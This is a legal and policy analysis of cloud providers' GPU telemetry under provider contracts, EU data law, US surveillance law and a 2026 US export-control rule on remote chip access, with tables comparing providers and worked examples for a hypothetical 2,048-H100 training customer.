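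Google Cloud's *Cloud Privacy Notice* separates Customer Data, which the customer provides for processing, from Service Data, which it defines as personal information that Google collects or generates while running the service. Service Data includes resource identifiers, usage, crash reports and performance metrics, which seem to cover most operational telemetry. But a temperature reading from a company's GPU may not relate to any person, in which case it falls outside both categories, much as it does at AWS.

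CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022) define Customer Data as all data that the customer uploads to CoreWeave's infrastructure or creates on it. It is unclear whether a customer "creates" a utilization reading by running a program or CoreWeave creates it by measuring the GPU. CoreWeave's *Privacy Policy* (2026) suggests the latter, since it lists system performance among the usage metrics that CoreWeave collects for its own purposes. The two documents are also hard to reconcile, because the terms allow CoreWeave to use Customer Data only as the privacy policy permits, but the policy doesn't apply to personal data that CoreWeave handles solely on a customer's behalf.

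None of these definitions mentions GPU counters, so most entries in this table are interpretations.

| Record | AWS | Microsoft | Google Cloud | CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU readings the provider takes itself | Usage information | Generated data; personal if linked to a user | Service Data if personal, otherwise unclear | Probably usage metrics |
| GPU readings the customer's agent uploads | Probably content | Probably Customer Data | Probably Customer Data | Customer Data |
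| Server names and tags | Not content | Probably Customer Data | Service Data | Unclear |
| Job names and container labels | Unclear | Probably Customer Data | Unclear | Probably Customer Data |
| A program's own logs | Content | Customer Data | Customer Data | Customer Data |
| Crash dump sent to support | Probably content | Professional Services Data | Unclear | Unclear |

The first two rows show that the same reading can be protected differently depending on who took it. If the example customer's own agent sends GPU utilization to CloudWatch, the customer has transferred data to AWS for storage, so the readings are probably content. AWS staff could then look at them only to run the service or obey the law. That limit wouldn't apply if AWS measured the same GPU through the server's management controller.

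Crash dumps matter most because they can contain model weights or users' prompts. CoreWeave may use support communications, including messages on Slack, to develop and improve its products. A dump attached to such a message might instead count as Customer Data, so a customer would be wise to settle which applies before sending one. Microsoft applies different commitments once its support staff escalate a request to a product engineering team, which could well happen with a difficult GPU fault.

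### Uses, retention and recipients

The table covers records that the provider collects or generates. All four companies may also disclose data when the law requires it.

| Provider | Main permitted uses | How long it keeps records | Who else may receive them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Improving its services, but not competing with the customer | No period given for telemetry | No list for telemetry |
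| Microsoft | Running, repairing and securing the service; aggregated statistics for a fixed list of business purposes | Personal data stored in the service: up to 180 days after the subscription ends | Subcontractors; anyone the customer chooses |
| Google Cloud | Running, securing and improving services; recommendations; preventing abuse | Most types: up to 180 days; billing: typically at least five years | The customer's administrators and resellers; companies that process data for Google |
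| CoreWeave | Operating, securing, analyzing and improving services | As long as necessary, with no fixed period | Vendors, affiliates and potential buyers of the company |

The AWS entries are based on the AWS customer agreement and general service terms, but individual services can have additional rules. Customers would have to ask AWS when it deletes their power readings.

If the example customer finished its run on November 30, 2026, Google could have deleted most of its operational records by the end of May 2027, but would probably keep the billing records until late 2031. An investigator who arrived a year after the run might therefore have only the billing records, which can't show whether training took place. However, Google Cloud can keep usage logs for over a year if it suspects fraud or abuse. According to ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Privacy* (2026), Google added a section on Turkish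 law to its privacy notice in October 2026, and that section also gives a limit of 180 days for most operational data.

Microsoft previously gave customers six months' notice before a new subcontractor could access their data. Since May 2026, the notice period has been only 30 days for subcontractors that support AI features, as PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026) explains, although customers can block them until six months after the notice. The shorter period might apply if Microsoft hired an outside company to classify workloads with AI and that company needed customer data.

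Providers often have more freedom to use aggregated data, but aggregation protects a large customer less than a small one. If the example customer rented half the H100s in one data center, average GPU use across that building would mostly reflect that customer's work.

### Could a provider classify workloads under these terms?

A provider is probably allowed to classify workloads to enforce its own rules. AWS forbids customers to mine cryptocurrency, which would be hard to enforce without some way to recognize mining. AWS can also ask customers for information to check that they are complying. Google Cloud uses algorithms to find patterns in Service Data, partly to prevent abuse and protect the public. CoreWeave reserves the right to read any information it reasonably believes it needs to investigate violations of its terms.

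However, none of these general terms forbids training a large model, so a provider that wanted to find large training runs would need another reason. The easiest to justify is improving the service, for example by classifying jobs to plan capacity or predict failures.

Microsoft has less freedom to do this. Beyond running the service, it may turn usage logs into aggregated statistics for billing, sales commissions, financial reporting and internal planning, including capacity planning. It could therefore calculate that large training jobs used 8 percent of Azure's GPUs, but it could determine that a named customer was training a large model only if it needed to know this to run or secure the service. These limits cover customer, support and personal data, however, so readings with no link to a person may again fall outside them.

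Heim and colleagues think providers could classify workloads mostly with records they already have, and without compromising privacy. If so, a provider would mainly have to tell customers about the new use, with little change to its policies. The proposal also largely respects the line between content and telemetry. Heim and colleagues don't think providers can currently check what data a model was trained on, for example, without access to the customer's code and data.

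The opposing concern is that a conclusion can be more sensitive than the readings behind it. A month of power readings could reveal the example customer's training schedule, even though a single reading reveals almost nothing. Information like this could be a trade secret, which the law generally protects if its secrecy makes it valuable and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The contracts mostly classify data by its source and rarely address what someone could infer from it.

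Heim and colleagues have the better argument on collection, since most of the readings already exist. Their argument is weaker on how the conclusions drawn from those readings are used. An engineer who identifies a training run to fix a network fault does little harm, but the same finding could be damaging if it reached a rival or the provider's own model developers. AWS's promise not to compete covers use by its own developers. Microsoft bars market research aimed at creating new products. Google's notice contains no similar promise, and it allows Google to combine Service Data with information from its other products.

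Providers also differ in how quickly they could add classification to their terms. AWS can change its agreement by posting a new version, which normally takes effect immediately. Microsoft generally keeps the same data protection terms for the length of a subscription, so it might have to wait until customers renew before using existing data in a new way.

### What a large customer can negotiate

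Big customers can negotiate their own terms. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, which CoreWeave published in a 2025 securities filing, defines "Customer Information" as all data that CoreWeave receives, collects or otherwise obtains in connection with the agreement. This should include telemetry. Meta owns the information, and CoreWeave may use it only to provide the service and must delete it when it is no longer needed for that purpose.

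The Meta agreement also narrows CoreWeave's right to access information. The standard terms allow access to investigate violations and to protect the public, but the equivalent clause in Meta's agreement leaves out both reasons. CoreWeave can still access information to deal with fraud, security risks and technical problems, and it must notify Meta where the law allows.

CoreWeave could argue that temperature readings from its hardware belong to it because it owns the equipment, but it would find it much harder to justify using Meta's power readings to study Meta's training schedule.

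This seriously weakens the idea that classification needs little change of policy. The companies that train the largest models are also the most likely to negotiate their contracts, so a provider might have to renegotiate the agreements that matter most. The example customer, which would pay several million dollars for its month, might have enough bargaining power to get at least some of these terms.

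Google offers a more standardized alternative, a Service Data Addendum, which some organizations sign. Under the addendum, the organization decides how to use the personal information in its Service Data, and Google follows a supplemental notice.

### When is telemetry personal data?

The GDPR, the EU's main data-protection law, protects people rather than companies, so the example customer can't use it to keep its training schedule secret. A GPU temperature reading isn't personal data by itself, but it becomes personal data if the provider can link it to an identifiable person, for example through a username in the scheduler.

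Codes can be personal data too. Microsoft's *Understand data lifecycle* says that the personal data in its diagnostic and service-generated records is mostly unique, machine-generated numbers that can be linked to users. The example customer's sample scheduler entry shows a job run under `svc-ml`, which looks like a shared account, so that entry may not be personal data. If an engineer had submitted the job under their own username, the entry would be a record of that person's work. Joining it to the GPU counters could make the counter readings personal data.

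The GDPR distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which follows the controller's instructions. Microsoft's *Learn key privacy terms and categories of data* describes the company as a processor for most customer use of its online services and a controller for a limited set of its own business operations. A provider that classified workloads for its own purposes would be the controller of any personal data it used, and would need a legal basis for using it. For their usage records, Google Cloud and CoreWeave mostly rely on "legitimate interests", a basis that requires a company to weigh its interests against those of the people the data is about.

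The GDPR also requires a controller to collect personal data for specific purposes. The controller may not later use the data in a way that is incompatible with those purposes unless the people concerned consent or a law provides for the new use. Compatibility depends on how closely the old and new purposes are related, the context in which the controller collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the likely consequences of the new use, and the safeguards.

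Using a scheduler's failure records to predict more failures would probably pass this test, but using them to rank a customer's engineers by how often their jobs crash probably wouldn't. Looking for large training runs is harder to judge, especially if the provider plans to report them outside the company. A provider could avoid most of the problem by removing usernames before running its classifier, which needs only hardware readings. This would protect the engineers but not their employer's secrets.

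In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, so that information would count as personal only for an organization with reasonable means of identifying the person. The change would make little difference to cloud providers, because they usually hold their users' account details. It would matter more to researchers who receive job traces with coded usernames.

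### Can customers take their telemetry with them?

The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 12, 2025, is meant to make switching cloud providers easier. It gives customers a right to export their input and output data, including metadata that their use of the service generates or helps to generate. The right doesn't cover the provider's trade secrets or intellectual property. Contracts must list what customers can export, and providers can withhold some data about how their service works internally if doing so doesn't obstruct the switch.

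GPU counters are arguably metadata that the customer's work helped to generate. A provider could object that power readings and fault logs reveal how its data center works, and that customers don't need old temperature readings to move to another cloud. The customer has a stronger claim to scheduler records, because it may need them to divide costs among its teams or decide how many GPUs to rent next.

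CoreWeave's *EU Data Act Addendum* (2025) applies to European customers that ordered on or after the date the Act took effect. A customer can leave with two months' notice, but it must still pay the full price of its order and export or delete its Customer Data before leaving. The addendum doesn't mention telemetry, so the right to export GPU readings may depend on whether the customer "created" them. The addendum also excludes services that CoreWeave has customized for the customer, which may include some of the largest clusters.

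The example customer couldn't use the right to leave early, because its 30-day rental would end before the notice period did. But it might be able to see some of the records if it disputed a service credit for downtime. CoreWeave would decide the dispute using its system logs and monitoring reports, which the customer could ask to audit.

The Data Act also requires contracts to guarantee that the provider erases exportable data once a customer has switched and had time to retrieve it. If exportable data includes telemetry, the provider might have to delete records that an investigator would later want. The Commission's November 2025 proposal would relax the switching rules for some custom-made services under older contracts, but it wouldn't settle whether GPU counters are exportable.

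### What could the provider do with the example customer's records?

If the example customer rents a managed cluster on standard terms, the uses in the middle column are ordinary parts of running a cloud. Those in the last column would need clearer permission, or at least a careful reading of the contract.

| Record | Clearly permitted use | Doubtful use |
|---|---|---|
| Bill | Charging for 184,320 instance-hours | Giving a research group an estimate of the customer's training compute |
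| GPU counters | Finding slow or faulty GPUs | Checking whether the customer is training a large model, for reasons unrelated to the service |
| Power readings | Keeping 64 racks within their circuit limits | Predicting when the customer will release a model |
| Fault logs | Replacing the broken GPU in node-017 | Telling another customer how often the run failed |
| Scheduler entries | Finding out why job 48213 stopped | Studying one engineer's working hours |
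| Crash dump | Fixing the fault that the customer reported | Working out the model's design |

The same analysis can support uses in both columns. To predict failures, the provider might compare GPUs working on the same job and discover that all 2,048 are in one training run. Other departments might also find this useful, even though the provider learned it for a permitted purpose. Google Cloud's sales team could probably use it to recommend a longer reservation, since Google Cloud lists cost-saving recommendations and information about related products among its uses of Service Data. Microsoft bars the use of customer and personal data for advertising or similar commercial purposes, so its sales team would first have to establish that the finding didn't rely on either.

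## When can a government obtain the records?

Cloud contracts generally let providers disclose records when the law requires it, so customers have to rely on the law for protection from governments. US law has for decades allowed investigators to demand one customer's records in a particular case. A government can also require every provider to check its customers continuously. Such requirements are much newer in cloud computing, and an important US one took effect on November 19, 2026.

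### Demanding one customer's records

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs most US demands for a cloud customer's records. It covers "remote computing services", which offer the public computer storage or processing over a communications network. Congress was thinking of companies that sent data to someone else's mainframe, but renting out GPUs over the internet fits the definition well. The main doubt is about clusters built for a single customer, which the provider may not be offering to the public. A customer would gain little by arguing this, because if the Act didn't apply, investigators could often get the same records with an ordinary subpoena.

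The Act protects the contents of communications more strictly than other records. It wasn't written with GPU telemetry in mind, so some entries in this table are interpretations.

| Record | Likely category | What a criminal investigator normally needs |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, network addresses, type and length of service | Basic subscriber information | Subpoena |
| GPU counters, power readings, fault logs | Other customer records | Court order |
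| Scheduler entries | Mostly other customer records, but launch commands may be content | Court order, or a warrant for the commands |
| Model weights, training data, crash dumps | Content | Warrant |

Investigators can usually issue a subpoena without asking a judge first. For the court order, they must give a judge specific facts showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation. A warrant requires the higher standard of probable cause. The Act lets investigators get some content without a warrant, but a federal appeals court held in 2010 that this was unconstitutional for email, and large providers now generally insist on a warrant for content.

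Trained weights probably count as content because the Act covers material that a provider's computers create by processing what the customer sent. A power reading comes from the provider's own equipment and isn't part of any message, so it probably isn't content, even if an analyst could infer from it that the customer was training a model.

Suppose prosecutors suspect that the example customer trained a model on stolen data. A subpoena would give them the company's name, how it paid and when it rented. If "type of service" includes the number and type of instances, they could also calculate the most computation the customer could have done. With a court order they could get power readings and find out whether the GPUs were busy, and perhaps whether all 2,048 were doing one job. They would need a warrant for the model itself.

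Investigators might also have to act quickly, since a provider may delete most of its telemetry within months. While they apply for an order, the Act lets them require the provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, and for another 90 if they renew the request. Since 2018, the Act has also covered records that a provider under US jurisdiction stores abroad.

The Act also limits what a provider may volunteer. A provider that noticed a suspicious training run couldn't send the customer's records to a US agency unless the customer consented, the provider received a legal demand, or one of a few exceptions applied, such as an emergency that threatened someone's life. But the Act lets the provider give the same telemetry to a private company, so a customer that wants to prevent this has to rely mainly on its contract.

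### Does the Constitution protect GPU readings?

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and investigators normally need a warrant to search for private information. Under the third-party doctrine, however, people lose most of this protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialed phone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979).

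In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to extend the third-party doctrine to a phone company's records of where a customer had been. Investigators had used an order under the Stored Communications Act to get 127 days of one man's location records. The Court held, five to four, that getting even seven days of such records was a search, for which the government generally needs a warrant. It reasoned that the records reveal much about a person's private life, that people can hardly avoid carrying a phone, and that the phone creates the records automatically.

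GPU telemetry is automatic too, since the example customer doesn't choose to send the operator a power reading every minute. The rest of the reasoning applies much less well. The readings describe machines rather than one person's movements, and a company can buy GPUs instead of renting them. The Court has also long given companies less privacy protection than individuals.

A case about electricity meters may help customers more. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), a federal appeals court held that a city's utility was searching homes when it recorded their electricity use every 15 minutes, because the readings could reveal what people were doing inside. But the court found the search reasonable, partly because the city wasn't collecting the data to investigate crimes. The case also concerned homes, which get the strongest protection under the Fourth Amendment,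 while a rented rack in a data center gets much less.

Under these precedents, a court order would probably be enough to obtain the example customer's GPU and power readings. In January 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Chatrie v. United States*, about warrants that require Google to identify phones near a crime scene. The ruling may strengthen or weaken the argument from *Carpenter*.

### The argument of *Compute Monitoring*

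A government that monitors AI development may want to know whether a model is dangerous, but a provider often can't tell without looking at the customer's data. In *Compute Monitoring* (*Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, 2025), Lu argues that forcing providers to look could be unconstitutional.

AWS, Microsoft and Google let customers hold their own encryption keys and offer confidential computing, which can block even the provider's access to the data. Lu argues that customers who use these protections keep a reasonable expectation of privacy, even though their data is on someone else's machines. In Lu's view, accepting a provider's terms of service amounts to consent only if the terms are specific and clear enough. Lu also argues that a law requiring providers to write decryption tools would violate the First Amendment, because code is expression and the law would compel speech.

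Lu treats reports of objective measurements, such as "processing power utilized or training duration", as constitutionally permissible, and acknowledges that the third-party doctrine may leave usage metrics unprotected. Lu is concerned instead about encrypted content and reports that require a subjective assessment.

This is a good way to separate telemetry from content, but it is harder to apply within telemetry. Reporting "training duration" requires a judgment, because the operator's bill shows only how long the rental lasted. The operator would first have to decide that the example customer's GPUs were training, and classifiers sometimes get that wrong. On Lu's reasoning, a rule requiring operators to report hours rented would be safer than one requiring hours of training.

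The Fourth Amendment restricts governments, not private companies, but Lu argues that a provider may count as a government agent if it has no reason of its own to monitor customers. Operators clearly have their own reasons to collect power readings and GPU counters. But if an operator built a classifier to detect AI training only because a regulator demanded one, the classifier would be easier to challenge than the readings it uses.

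Encryption also protects the customer much less here than in Lu's main examples. It hides weights and data, but the operator still knows how many servers the customer rented and how much electricity those servers used.

Lu's constitutional argument is weakest for the foreign companies that recent US rules target. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment didn't protect a Mexican citizen's property in Mexico from a search by US agents. A Chinese company renting GPUs in Japan would probably have no better claim.

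### Records held in Europe

Local law may give a foreign company more protection. If the example customer's servers were in Frankfurt, Article 32 of the EU Data Act would apply to most of their GPU and power readings, because it covers non-personal data held in the EU. The article requires cloud providers to take adequate steps to keep non-EU governments from getting such data when disclosure would conflict with EU or national law.

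A provider can comply with a foreign order that rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. If there is no agreement and a conflict is likely, it may comply only if the foreign legal system requires orders to be specific, proportionate and supported by reasons. A court there must also be able to review the provider's objections and take into account the interests that EU law protects. Even then, the provider may hand over only the minimum and must normally tell the customer first, unless that would undermine a criminal investigation.

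A US order for one suspect's power readings could plausibly meet these conditions. A demand for the names of all customers with more than 1,000 GPUs would be less likely to, since it isn't tied to any suspected offense. But these restrictions apply only when disclosure would conflict with EU or national law, and disclosing routine temperature logs may not. A customer could argue more convincingly that its training schedule is a trade secret. A US provider with servers in Frankfurt could then face a US order that covers records stored abroad and an EU law that restricts handing them over.

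### From customer checks to chip licenses

The Biden administration tried to make providers report large training runs even when no investigation was under way. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require reports when foreign customers train models that could help with malicious cyber activity. It also set a reporting threshold for computing clusters at 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, or about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision.

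In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule based partly on that order and partly on one from the first Trump administration. It would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report any training run in which a foreign customer trained a large model with potentially dangerous cyber capabilities. The report would have included the customer's name, address, means of payment, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses.

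Banks have similar duties, which the Supreme Court upheld in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), so the identity checks were probably lawful. The reports on training were harder to justify. The models they covered included general-purpose ones with at least tens of billions of parameters, and as Lu points out, the draft didn't say how to determine what a model was capable of. The example customer's provider couldn't reliably determine the number of parameters from telemetry, let alone whether the model could help with a cyberattack.

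The revocation of Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 left in place the earlier order on which the identity checks are based. In fall 2025 Lu still described the rule as a draft, and a draft doesn't bind providers.

Export controls instead applied to the chips, and for years they left a large gap for renting chips remotely. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) made clear in May that, since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to companies with headquarters in China, even if the office receiving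 them is in another country. An exporter therefore needed a license to send the chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, but the subsidiary could generally rent the same chips from somebody else.

Meanwhile, the US made some direct sales easier. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began reviewing applications to sell certain chips to China and Macau case by case, instead of presumptively refusing them. The chips must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second, and the sale must meet further conditions. An H100 is below both limits. TPP measures a chip's peak computing power, so an exporter can calculate it from the chip's specifications without knowing anything about the buyer's work.

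### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of the rental gap with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips when the party involved has "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data center that provides a large amount of computing power to certain companies. Those companies are the ones headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a group of countries under US arms embargoes, which includes China. BIS reviews applications case by case.

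"A large amount" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The total includes linked data centers, which are facilities whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A provider therefore can't avoid the limit just by dividing a customer's GPUs among several buildings. It also can't avoid the rule by building the chips into foreign-made servers.

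The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data center bought them for other customers and later starts renting more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, its owner or operator, or whoever makes the transfer, needs a license. Data centers that were already doing this have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". The public can comment until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and how BIS adds up the GPUs. It also calls some of the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals contestable.

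Data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers thoroughly, which includes finding out whether a company from one of the listed countries owns or controls them, even through intermediaries. A bill alone is poor evidence of ownership, because the customer may be a Singapore company paying from a Singapore bank account. The provider would also need company registers and ownership documents. Since the rule covers indirect access, the provider may also have to find out who rents from its customers. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence can help establish where a chip is, but not who owns the company that rents it.

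The rule also amends the recordkeeping part of the export regulations. Those regulations generally require companies to keep records of an export transaction for five years and produce them if BIS asks. This requirement should cover sales contracts, invoices and ownership checks, but it is less clear that it would cover GPU counters.

A separate part of the rule requires licenses for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Shipments to companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. US providers therefore have a strong reason to keep clear records of who received which chips, but the exemption doesn't depend on what customers compute.

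### How many GPUs reach the threshold?

TPP is the chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length of the numbers. For an H100 at 16-bit precision:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

At 8-bit precision, the rate is twice as high and each number is half as long, so the result is the same. Unlike an estimate of training compute, the count therefore doesn't depend on the number format or an assumed utilization.

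| Chip | TPP | GPUs needed to exceed 12 million | Nodes of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | About 2,400 | 301 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | About 760 | 95 |
| B200 | 36,000 | About 330 | 42 |

The example customer's 2,048 H100s have a total of about 32 million TPP, 2.7 times the threshold. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would have the same total, because their slower links don't affect TPP.

In the sample billing line, the example customer's servers are in Oregon. The rule concerns exports and transfers in foreign countries, so it probably doesn't apply there. If the customer were instead the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company and rented the same 256 nodes in Japan, the provider could show that the rental was over the threshold by counting the GPUs from the bill and tracing the parent company from ownership records. It wouldn't need GPU counters or power readings.

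It is unclear whether BIS adds together all the Chinese companies in a data center or counts each one separately. Ten startups with 100 H100s each would together exceed the threshold, at about 15.8 million TPP, but each would be well below it on its own. The rule's summary refers in different places to "companies" and "an entity", so a careful provider would have to check the ownership of even its smaller customers until BIS clarifies this.

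The threshold is also a poor measure of how much training a customer can do, because it counts capacity but not how long the customer uses it. A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s and stay just under the limit. In a year at 40 percent utilization, it could perform about 9.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, more than four times what the example customer could do in its month at the same utilization. It may be reasonable for a regulator to accept this weakness, because providers can apply the rule with records they already have.

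### The exemption for recommendation systems

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that suggest products in online shops or posts on social media. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. To apply this exemption, a provider needs to know what kind of work the GPUs are doing, which it can't learn from the bill or ownership records.

GPU counters might help a little in telling recommendation systems from language models. Many recommendation systems spend much of their time looking up entries in large tables, which uses a lot of memory bandwidth and relatively little of the tensor cores. But a language model that is generating tokens can produce similar readings, and some newer recommendation systems use the same transformer design as language models. Classifiers that recognize training don't separate the two, since recommendation systems need training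 too.

Mixed use makes this harder. Suppose the example customer, again as a Chinese subsidiary in Japan, used 1,300 of its GPUs for recommendations and 748 to train a language model. If exempt work doesn't count toward the threshold, only the 748 GPUs count, and their total of about 11.8 million TPP is just below it. Moving 11 more GPUs to the language model would put the customer above the threshold. No published classifier is accurate enough to detect a difference of 11 GPUs in 2,048.

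A provider will probably have to ask customers to state in writing what they are running. That statement may not be enough, because under US export rules, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it, and the government can infer that awareness from deliberate avoidance of the facts. If the provider's engineers had found a 2,048-GPU language-model run while fixing a network fault, the provider would struggle to defend relying on a statement that said "product recommendations". A provider that rents out virtual machines and has no GPU counters could rely on the statement more easily.
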